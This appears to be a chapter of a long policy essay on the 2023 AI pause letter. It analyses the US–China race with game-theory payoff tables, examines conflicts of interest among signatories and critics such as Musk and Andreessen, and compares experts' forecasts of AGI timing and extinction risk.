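Xi has called technology the "front line and main battlefield" of international competition. Williams (2025) quotes him and concludes that the stakes "will not permit either nation to relent". Xi's remark is strong evidence that Beijing would not choose to fall behind, but weaker evidence about what it would do if both countries could stop together.

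China's government did restrain its AI companies in 2023, though for its own reasons. On 11 April, five days after the Chamber's statement, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public, and required the service's output to reflect "core socialist values". The final rules, which took effect on 15 August, were milder and exempted research that did not lead to a public service. Baidu had presented Ernie Bot on 16 March but opened it to the general public only on 31 August.

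Beijing therefore held back a leading chatbot for about as long as FLI wanted to pause training. But it was regulating products and leaving research alone, as Yann LeCun had recommended, and it was more worried about what chatbots might say than about losing control of them. The episode shows that China was willing to slow its companies down, but not that it would have paused training.

A few Chinese scientists supported the letter. The best known was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had led the drafting of AI principles published in Beijing in 2019. Xi Jinping's name also appeared on the list for a while, but that signature was a hoax. Zeng's signature shows that the fear of uncontrolled AI was not limited to the West, but he did not run a company that was training large models and could not commit the government.

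### Three versions of the race

People who say that China would not pause usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, as Sundar Pichai did when he described American companies. Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the winner of the race is to lose control of what it builds.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Suppose that building it first is worth 10 to a country and coming second is worth −10. If the winner loses control of it, both countries suffer a disaster worth −90 to each. Two countries that race are equally likely to win. If the chance of losing control is 5 per cent, the average results are as follows, with America's first in each pair.

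| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **America races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

America does better by racing whether China pauses (a payoff of 5 instead of 0) or races (−4.5 instead of −14). China faces the same choice, so both race, and Schmidt's argument holds under these numbers.

The next table changes only the chance of losing control, and gives America's results.

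| Chance of losing control | Both pause | America races alone | America pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 30% | 0 | −20 | −34 | −27 |
| 100% | 0 | −90 | −90 | −90 |

At 30 per cent, each country prefers to pause if the other pauses, because winning is no longer worth the danger, but still prefers to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, in which both countries pause or both race. Both pausing is the better outcome, and the countries need only enough confidence in each other to reach it.

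The dilemma becomes an assurance game when the chance of losing control exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the cost of disaster. Here that is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, uses the same model and gives a threshold of 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if disaster is 99 times as bad. Several heads of American AI companies have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, or at least refused to call it negligible. By their own estimates, they may well not be in a prisoner's dilemma with China.

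The formula does not include the harm of coming second, even though the China argument is mostly about that harm. But the worse it would be to come second, the more confident a country must be that its rival will pause before it pauses itself. At a 30 per cent risk of disaster, America should pause if it thinks there is at least a 26 per cent chance that China will do the same. If defeat by China were as bad as the disaster itself, the figure would rise to 64 per cent. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published the gloomier view that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. On these numbers, that is true if a state expects its rival to race, but not if it has good reason to think its rival has stopped.

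Katzke and Futerman (2025) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that inspection can be imperfect as long as it makes each side confident enough. They also think a project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres.

Max Tegmark's version is the bottom row of the table. "It's not actually an arms race," he told Euronews (2024), "it's just a suicide race." If whoever builds AGI is sure to lose control of it, a country that pauses gives up nothing, whatever its rival does. Tegmark expected both governments to see this and stop their own companies, and then, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, to push other countries into a treaty. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that loss of control is certain, and Andreessen disagreed with him on that point.

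Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, gave a less absolute version in Time (2023). She compared humanity to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go first. Unlike the tables, her analogy allows that each extra runner may add to the danger. If two hurried projects are more likely to end in disaster than one, a country might do better not to race even after its rival has started.

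### Who is ahead, and by how much

The tables assume that the two countries are equals, which they were not in 2023. Models in which one country leads are more favourable to a pause in some ways and less favourable in others.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found that the dilemma in their title exists only under certain conditions. They compare a cautious strategy with a hurried one. Let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first and *B* the value of reaching it second, *c* the shared cost of the dangers that haste brings, and *x* the chance that a cautious country still gets there first against a hurried one. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

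(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *c* is 1. If caution cuts a country's chance of coming first from 50 per cent to 10, the left side is 2.4, and both countries hurry. If it cuts the chance only to 40 per cent, the left side is 0.6, and they can cooperate. The outcome depends on how far a delay changes the odds, which depends on the size of the lead. A six-month pause would have changed the odds much less for a country with a lead of a year or more than for one level with its rival. Abraham and colleagues also noted that a second mover may benefit from the first mover's efforts, which would reduce the reward for hurrying.

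*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the objection that Schmidt and the Chamber had in mind more directly. In one of its four scenarios, called "Subversion", the leading country decides to pause because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway. The country behind then races, because it sees a chance to overtake and worries less about disaster. This could happen, and inspections would not prevent it, because the country behind would not want the agreement.

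Roussel and colleagues also found that the temptation to race is strongest when the countries are evenly matched. If they are right, a pause was easier to sustain in 2023 than it would be now. Two of them work for FLI, including its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, so they had an interest in the answer. Their conclusion is modest, though. They found that a ban on superintelligence can serve a country's own interest once its leaders think losing control would be bad enough, but that the room for one "currently appears limited".

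### Losing the lead against losing control

All these games concern superintelligence, but in 2023 the next model after GPT-4 was not going to be superintelligent. A slightly better model would not have given either country control of the world and was unlikely to destroy it. It was therefore hard for FLI to claim that six months of training carried a large risk of extinction, or for its opponents to claim that a six-month pause would decide the balance of power for the century.

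Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to build superintelligence. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overwhelm a nuclear-armed state, but losing control of something that powerful would be as great a threat to the country that built it. They add that a small group in charge of it could overthrow its own government as easily as a foreign one, so an American victory in the race might not save democracy.

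They do not think this settles the matter in every case. In one of their examples, America believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. If America holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which America regards as just as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. An agreement that lowered the 20 per cent chance could change its mind.

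Andreessen's position holds up better against this criticism than Schmidt's or Hinton's. If AI is only a tool, what matters is who owns it, and a dictator could do harm with a surveillance system that has no will of its own. But Andreessen reached his conclusion by denying that AI itself is dangerous, so the China argument would not persuade someone who thinks it is.

Racing could also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A country that expects to lose the race might attack its rival's data centres before the rival finishes. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the contest between America and China and finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that the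 two countries would end up sabotaging each other.

In 2023 Schmidt had warned that stopping would help China, but by March 2025 he also saw a danger in trying too hard to win. That month he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI. They argued against an all-out American project to build superintelligence, partly because China would have every reason to sabotage it.

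### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek

China caught up with GPT-4 sooner than Toner, Xiao and Ding's sources had suggested. Baidu claimed in October 2023 that its latest Ernie model matched GPT-4, though few outsiders agreed. By May and June 2024, models from the start-up 01.AI and from Alibaba were scoring about as well as versions of GPT-4 in public comparisons. That was about 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so a six-month pause would have left America around eight months ahead if Chinese progress had been entirely independent.

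It was not entirely independent. 01.AI had built its first model on the architecture of Meta's LLaMA.

Estimates of the gap still varied widely in 2024. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that China was two years behind, and a reporter for Fortune (2024) agreed after attending an AI conference in Shanghai. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, thought that laboratories in the two countries were nearing parity. The estimates differed partly because people were measuring different things, such as how long China took to match a particular model, how good its best product was that month, or how many advanced chips it could buy.

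On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought.

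DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China after the 2022 controls. The controls had therefore not stopped China from getting close, though they may have kept it from getting closer. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek had also worked out for itself how to train models to reason, which OpenAI had kept secret, and published its method. This history falls somewhere in the middle column of the table, where the follower both copies and invents.

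Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

China has taken the lead in open-weight models. Andrew Ng wrote in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* that businesses had planned for a future in which China dominated open-weight models, and that "we are there at this moment". In April 2026 Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz complained that Chinese developers had "quietly captured" open-source AI. He wrote in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026) that DeepSeek's models were running inside every major American company. That is surely an exaggeration, but American companies are increasingly using Chinese models. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees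 named Airbnb and DoorDash among them.

Horowitz blamed the Biden administration for favouring closed models. But Andreessen's 2023 essay, as Wladawsky-Berger noted in a summary of it, called for America to beat China and also for no restrictions on open-source AI. These goals are in tension, because a company that publishes its model's weights gives them to its rivals too. Anyone worried mainly about the length of the American lead should worry at least as much about American companies publishing their weights as about a six-month pause. Verdon defends open models on other grounds, but they are hard to defend as a way to protect that lead.

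### What nobody has tried

Schmidt and the Chamber were therefore mostly wrong in 2023 to assume that China was close behind, but that premise is mostly right now. The same is true of the claim that a six-month pause would erase America's lead. Such a pause today could use up all but a few weeks of a seven-month lead, or the whole lead if the gap is now near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The critics' argument was weak in 2023 but is now a good one, at least against a pause that China does not join.

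Their supporters have used the argument about China against much smaller measures too. Writing for the Chamber of Commerce in June, Bradley (2025) cited China's progress as a reason to stop American states from passing their own AI laws, most of which would not have delayed the training of any model. When FLI published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute replied that a pause by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the $53 billion that Alibaba was investing in trying to build superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues.

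The premise that China would not stop remains untested, though the American and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of AI. Both signed a declaration on those risks, along with more than 20 other countries, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva to discuss the subject in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi has since mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech. None of this has limited the size or ability of the models that either country may train.

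Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to stop if the other does. Only such an offer would reveal whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A refusal would support Schmidt's view, while acceptance with inspections would support Katzke and Futerman's. The United States could have made the offer in 2023 with a lead of more than a year, but its lead is now a few months.

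Hinton refused to sign the 2023 letter, which he thought made no sense because the research would move to China. He signed FLI's 2025 statement, although Chinese laboratories were by then much closer to American ones than in 2023.

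## Accusations of self-interest on both sides

Marc Andreessen accused the heads of AI companies of wanting regulation to keep out competitors, and his opponents pointed out that he invested in AI. Both sides had a point. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on his employer, but few others in the dispute had taken that precaution.

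### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen took his charge from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1976 joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. Yandle expected companies to complain about costly rules but found that some were afraid he would get rid of the rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal liquor when the bars were shut.

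In 1999, Yandle refined the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that a social regulation lasts only if both groups want it, because moral appeals and campaign money each fail alone. He also noticed that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. They would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but never a ban on drinking it. He advised looking for signs of their influence, such as tougher standards for new plants than for old ones. In one of his examples, the timber company Weyerhaeuser hired biologists to look for the habitat of the threatened spotted owl, though not on its own land. Rules to protect the owl restricted logging on 320,000 of the company's acres but closed more than five million acres of federal forest. Timber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81 per cent.

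Andreessen applied the story to national Prohibition and then to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules end up serving the firms they govern. His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to rein in "too big to fail" banks, but he wrote that it left them much larger. He also considered anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" a probable bootlegger. Alan Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

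### Who would have profited from a pause

Andreessen published his essay in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman told the Senate that he wanted a federal agency to license the most capable models. Yandle's theory fits that proposal well, because a company with billions in revenue could easily afford a $10 million licence, while the same fee would put a company with five employees out of business. Altman did say that the rules should leave small companies alone.

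Yandle's theory fits the pause letter less well. The letter did contain one of his clues, a grandfather clause, since it exempted every model already on sale. OpenAI had the most to gain from that, because its GPT-4 set the limit. Yet neither Altman nor the heads of the other leading laboratories signed. Their absence proves little by itself, because Yandle's bootleggers leave the moral arguments to the Baptists. But Altman also criticised the letter in public, which suggests that he was not quietly supporting it. FLI also asked for liability, whereas Yandle thought that companies prefer detailed federal rules to lawsuits, in which an unpredictable judge may shut them down. If Yandle was right that moral appeals never succeed alone, the pause failed partly because so few companies supported it out of self-interest.

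Yann LeCun repeated the charge that October, when he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety measures from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Anthropic said, after winning amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. The opposition fits Yandle's theory, because a rule that binds only the largest companies does not protect them from smaller competitors. But the episode counts against Andreessen's broader claim that the industry's leaders were behind the drive for AI regulation. In 2025 OpenAI's president and Andreessen were contributing to the same super PAC.

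The charge deserves to be taken more seriously now than in 2023. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other. A joint slowdown would make AI safer if the laboratories are right about the danger, but it would also spare each of them the money it spends only to keep up with the others. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to do less. From outside, a sincere safety agreement looks much like a cartel, because both need every leading company to hold back at once. Yandle's clues are the best way to tell them apart. If established companies could keep selling their present models while a newcomer had to pass expensive tests to sell an equivalent one, Andreessen's suspicion would be justified.

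### Musk

Elon Musk had the clearest conflict of interest of any signatory. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* cited a Nevada filing that named him as the company's sole director. The filing is dated 9 March 2023, so he had incorporated an AI company 13 days before the letter's date of 22 March. Fortune (2023) reported that he had bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it by April. He launched the company publicly as xAI in July.

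When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog that wrongly says he signed before xAI was incorporated.

Reid Hoffman said in July 2023 that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a pause while accelerating his own effort (Fortune, 2023). Hoffman also had an interest, as a co-founder of Inflection. Musk explained that AGI now looked certain to arrive, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that he did not want one company to dominate (Fortune, 2023).

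The pause would have suited Musk. A company with no model would lose nothing from a ceiling at GPT-4's level, and it would gain six months on the leader. His calls for restraint have tended to come when he was behind. In August 2026 he argued that his company had to build powerful AI before others did, an argument Landymore (2026) found incomprehensible in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. Less than three weeks later he joined Amodei and Altman in asking the industry to slow down, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Musk then suggested that rival laboratories, including leading Chinese ones, should examine each other's models before release (International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026)). A few months earlier he had conceded in court that xAI had a "very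 small market share", as The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand* reported. Mutual inspection is a good idea, but the company furthest behind would learn the most from it.

Two facts do not fit the cynical reading of Musk's motives. He gave FLI $10 million for safety research in 2015, before he had helped to found any AI company, and he supported SB 1047 in 2024, although xAI was by then planning models large enough to fall under it. His fear of AI therefore predates his commercial interest in a pause, but it has not stopped him from building models such as Grok-3.

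### FLI's money and the other signatories

Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, risked little by signing. The company was best known for an image generator, and its language models were far too small for the pause to affect. He said at the time that he did not agree with everything in the letter or think six months was the best idea. When he resigned in March 2024, he said he would work on decentralised AI, which he had also promoted while running the company, so leaving does not seem to have changed his opinions.

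Reporters often described FLI as under Musk's control, and IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) called it "Musk-funded", which was out of date. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency tokens then valued at about $665 million, more than 60 times what Musk donated in 2015. FLI did not need to please Musk after that, and its later conduct suggests that it wasn't trying to. In 2025 it proposed a ban on superintelligence that would stop xAI's most ambitious work.

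FLI also has another kind of interest, because an organisation that campaigns against a danger matters more when people believe the danger is real. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted an account of AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI". But every campaign has this kind of interest, including her own against AI's present harms.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Two years later he signed the pause letter, which asked Anthropic and other labs to pause training their most powerful models. Eric Schmidt invested in the same round but opposed the pause, so their stakes in Anthropic can't explain why they disagreed.

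### The critics' holdings

Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI, announced on 23 March 2023, the day after the date on the letter. The firm also bought shares in OpenAI that spring, and in 2024 it invested in xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, was the letter's most famous signatory. Marc Andreessen had sat on Meta's board since 2008. He therefore had money in several of the incumbents he was accusing, and regulatory capture would have both enriched him and hurt his start-ups.

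Ben Thompson of Stratechery told Andreessen that he was wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to "talk one's book", or promote what they own. Andreessen jokingly accused him of bigotry and said that he tried not to mention specific companies because regulators supervise his firm. That keeps him from advertising any one company, but not from writing an essay that argues for leaving the whole industry alone.

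Andreessen's interests have not changed much since 2023, so nobody can observe whether his opinions would change with them. His optimism about technology goes back at least to 2011, when he wrote "Why Software Is Eating the World". His arguments against regulation look more opportunistic. Thompson asked how he could want America both to beat China and to publish its models, and wondered whether he had brought up China because it would "resonate in Washington". Andreessen replied that Chinese spies were probably getting nightly updates from every American laboratory anyway. If so, America had no lead in knowledge to lose by pausing, and one of his main reasons for opposing restrictions no longer holds.

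Meta's position did change with its commercial interests. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give away language models that its rivals had to sell, and Mark Zuckerberg made that argument publicly in 2024. By July 2025 Meta was spending heavily to build "superintelligence", and he wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave safety as the reason, which may be sincere, but the timing also suited Meta's business.

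LeCun made his argument about machines and dominance four years before the letter, defended it while working for Zuckerberg at Meta, and still held it after he left. His new company also profits if investors think language models are a dead end, but he held that opinion before he started the company.

Guillaume Verdon co-founded Extropic in 2022, the same year he helped write the founding texts of e/acc. Until Forbes identified him in December 2023, his readers could not know that he was designing AI hardware while urging them to accelerate AI, whereas Musk's filing was a public record. Extropic announced $14.1 million in funding, also in December 2023. A six-month limit on giant training runs would have had little effect on a company with no product to sell, but a general loss of enthusiasm for AI would have hurt it. Because the company and the movement began together, their timing doesn't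 show which shaped the other.

Schmidt had the closest ties to government. He chaired a national commission on AI and security from 2018 to 2021, and CNBC later reported that he and his funds made more than 50 investments in AI companies during that period. In November 2023 he was among the billionaires who put $300 million into a French non-profit AI lab, according to Fortune (2023). His business interests would explain opposition to the pause, but they do not explain why he argued against an all-out American race to superintelligence in 2025, when he still had a large stake in the industry.

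### What an interest proves

Andreessen wrote that it was not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", but he then spent several paragraphs on motives. We can learn less from the fact that someone holds an opinion when that person stands to gain from it. Suppose a listener thinks a pause is as likely to be wise as unwise, and then hears someone recommend it. The chances in the table are invented.

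| Who recommends the pause | Chance they would do so if it is wise | Chance if it is unwise | Listener's new belief that it is wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-informed outsider | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Someone who profits from it | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Someone who loses money by it | 40% | 5% | 89% |

The recommendation in the second row is not evidence for or against the pause, though people who expose a motive usually conclude that the pause is unwise. Tallinn belongs closer to the third row, as would a laboratory head who accepted a slowdown that really lost the company its lead.

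Self-interest matters when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something, so Altman's mattered a great deal when he said OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Readers can check Stuart Russell's example of the robot and the coffee without trusting him. In 2026 Musk's lawyers wanted Russell, who had also signed the letter, as an expert witness against OpenAI, but that did not change the argument he had made in 2019.

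The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, would not let him tell the jury about the risk of extinction, because the trial was about a charity's obligations. When Musk's lawyer insisted that the risk was real, she answered, "I believe that you believe that", and called it ironic that his client was "developing the same technology", as Piedmont Exedra reported. The irony reflects on Musk, but it has no bearing on whether the technology is dangerous.

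Knowing people's motives still helps in finding the likely gaps in their arguments. Investors tend to overlook harms that fall on people other than the innovators, as Andreessen did. Groups that campaign against a danger tend to say more about the danger than about whether their remedy would work, as FLI did.

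## How near each side thought powerful AI was

Molly White wrote that effective altruists and accelerationists both assumed AGI was close. The view that the two sides shared an ideology depends on that claim, which would mean they agreed AGI was near and argued only about whether to welcome it. Several people who signed the pause letter did think AGI was near, and so did several who refused to sign. But Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who made the best-known technical case against the pause, thought AGI was decades away, and many other critics gave no date.

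### Who said what in 2023

Max Tegmark expected powerful AI soon. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) called superintelligence a more short-term issue than climate change or most people's retirement planning. He relied on the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. Tegmark also cited a prediction market forecast that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year.

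In August 2023, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he was 90 per cent confident human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

The table shows what these two and nine others said in 2023. A blank means the sources in the last column record no view on that point.

| Person | When AGI might come | How dangerous it is | What to do | Source |
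|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | April: sooner than most people's retirement | April: could drive humanity extinct | March: pause for six months | Tegmark; the pause letter |
| Yoshua Bengio | August: 5 to 20 years | 2023: 20% chance of catastrophe | March: signed the letter | Bengio; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Elon Musk | | June: will hit people "like an asteroid" | March: signed the letter | Taylor; the pause letter |
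| Gary Marcus | | | March: signed the letter | The pause letter |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | | March: everyone dies if anyone builds it under present conditions | March: stop large training runs indefinitely, worldwide | His TIME article |
| Yann LeCun | April: in the next few decades | June: an existential threat is "preposterously ridiculous" | April: regulate products, not research | His discussion with Ng; Taylor |
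| Andrew Ng | April: 30 to 50 years | December: 1 in 10 million chance of extinction in a century | April: no pause, more safety research | The same discussion; Constantin |
| Marc Andreessen | | June: the fear is a "category error" | June: no restrictions on the technology | His June essay |
| Guillaume Verdon | | December: "zero or near zero" | December: no pause; liability and markets | Truthdig; Lex Fridman Podcast |
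| Sam Altman | | Early 2023: at worst, "lights-out for all of us" | May: license the most capable models | Taylor; his Senate testimony |
| Eric Schmidt | | April: public concern "could be understated" | April: no pause, quick agreement on guardrails | Prakash |

Seven of the eleven people in the table have no date listed for powerful AI, though some of them surely had one in mind. Among the six critics, only LeCun and Ng named a period, and both put AGI far off. Andreessen's argument did not depend on a date, because he thought AI would be harmless whenever it came. The table therefore does not support the claim that both sides believed AGI was imminent. The two sides differ more clearly on danger, but Altman and Schmidt took the danger seriously and still opposed the pause.

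### The same forecast and different conclusions

Geoffrey Hinton is the clearest example of someone who expected powerful AI soon but did not support the letter. Tegmark quoted him telling CBS that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 years or less. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him among those who put the chance of catastrophe at about 50 per cent. His forecast was therefore close to Bengio's and he was more worried about the outcome, but he refused to sign because he expected the research to move to China.

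People who worked on forecasting AI also disagreed sharply. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that in a 2023 discussion Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave 2027, 2036 and 2073 as the dates by which transformative AI had an even chance of having arrived. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the same year Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI before 2037 at 80 per cent, although DeepMind's chief executive had not signed the letter.

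Bengio used a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard to explain why people with similar forecasts act differently. Fermi put the chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible at about 10 per cent, and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio argued that Fermi's attitude suits scientists, who should not announce results that the evidence does not yet support. He thought Szilard's suits people responsible for others' safety, who should prepare for a bad outcome before anyone has proved that it is coming.

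His distinction fits LeCun well, because he treated the lack of a blueprint for human-level AI as a reason to wait. It fits Andreessen less well, because he thought belief in the danger was confused, not just unproven.

Some of the disagreement about dates came from different definitions of powerful AI. In April 2023 LeCun meant a machine that equals people in every domain, and he pointed out that no robot could clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. Tegmark's AGI only had to learn and perform most intellectual tasks, including AI development. A machine could meet Tegmark's definition years before it met LeCun's, so both men's forecasts could turn out to be right. Tegmark's definition matters more for the pause, because Good's argument requires a machine that can do AI research, which doesn't have to include physical skills.

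### Why the signatories signed

In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students studying the letter's supporters, emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The contributors lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

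Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think a pause was the right step. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued having people, including industry figures, say publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because he expected the other signatories to give the letter an impact. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

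Supporters of the letter hoped to influence different people. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave companies a justification for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and said they would make a difference that a thousand signatures would not. Others wanted to reach the public. All of these supporters agreed that companies were developing AI too fast.

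These signatories worried mostly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and the power of a few companies. Several also objected to releasing systems that nobody understands. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, said that civil engineers do not build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it. A minority held the views that critics attributed to everyone on the list. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

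The sample is small. Three-quarters of the people the students contacted did not take part, and those who did may have been the most eager to explain that they did not believe everything in the letter. Even so, the replies show that a signature is poor evidence that someone thought AGI was near.

Bengio did think powerful AI was near, but his case for caution did not require AGI to arrive first. He wrote that he decided to sign after realising how much language models had learned about people and society, which "bad actors" might exploit. Someone could turn an apparently harmless model to malicious purposes with a small amount of extra training, at almost no cost. He also worried about losing control of AI.

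### What other researchers thought

The people in the table were famous, and most had taken a side in public, so surveys give a better idea of what ordinary researchers believed. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median researcher saw an even chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. The median in a similar 2022 survey was 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in about a year. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

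*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent loss of power. The average was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very large figures. The typical researcher therefore stood between Bengio and Ng on both questions. Tegmark had written in April, relying on the 2022 survey, that half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that this share ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent in 2023, so his claim is roughly right at the top of that range and too strong at the bottom.

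A public discussion at Harvard University, the event in the 2026 paper's title, shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked. Before it began, audience members gave an average of 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' figure. They answered a slightly different question, more than two years after the researchers did, but people who attend a discussion of AI risk are also more likely to be worried about it already.

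*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates why researchers' opinions differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, said how well they knew certain technical terms, read a short text chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

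| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
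| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

The two shares add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent must have agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI, as Bengio was when he signed.

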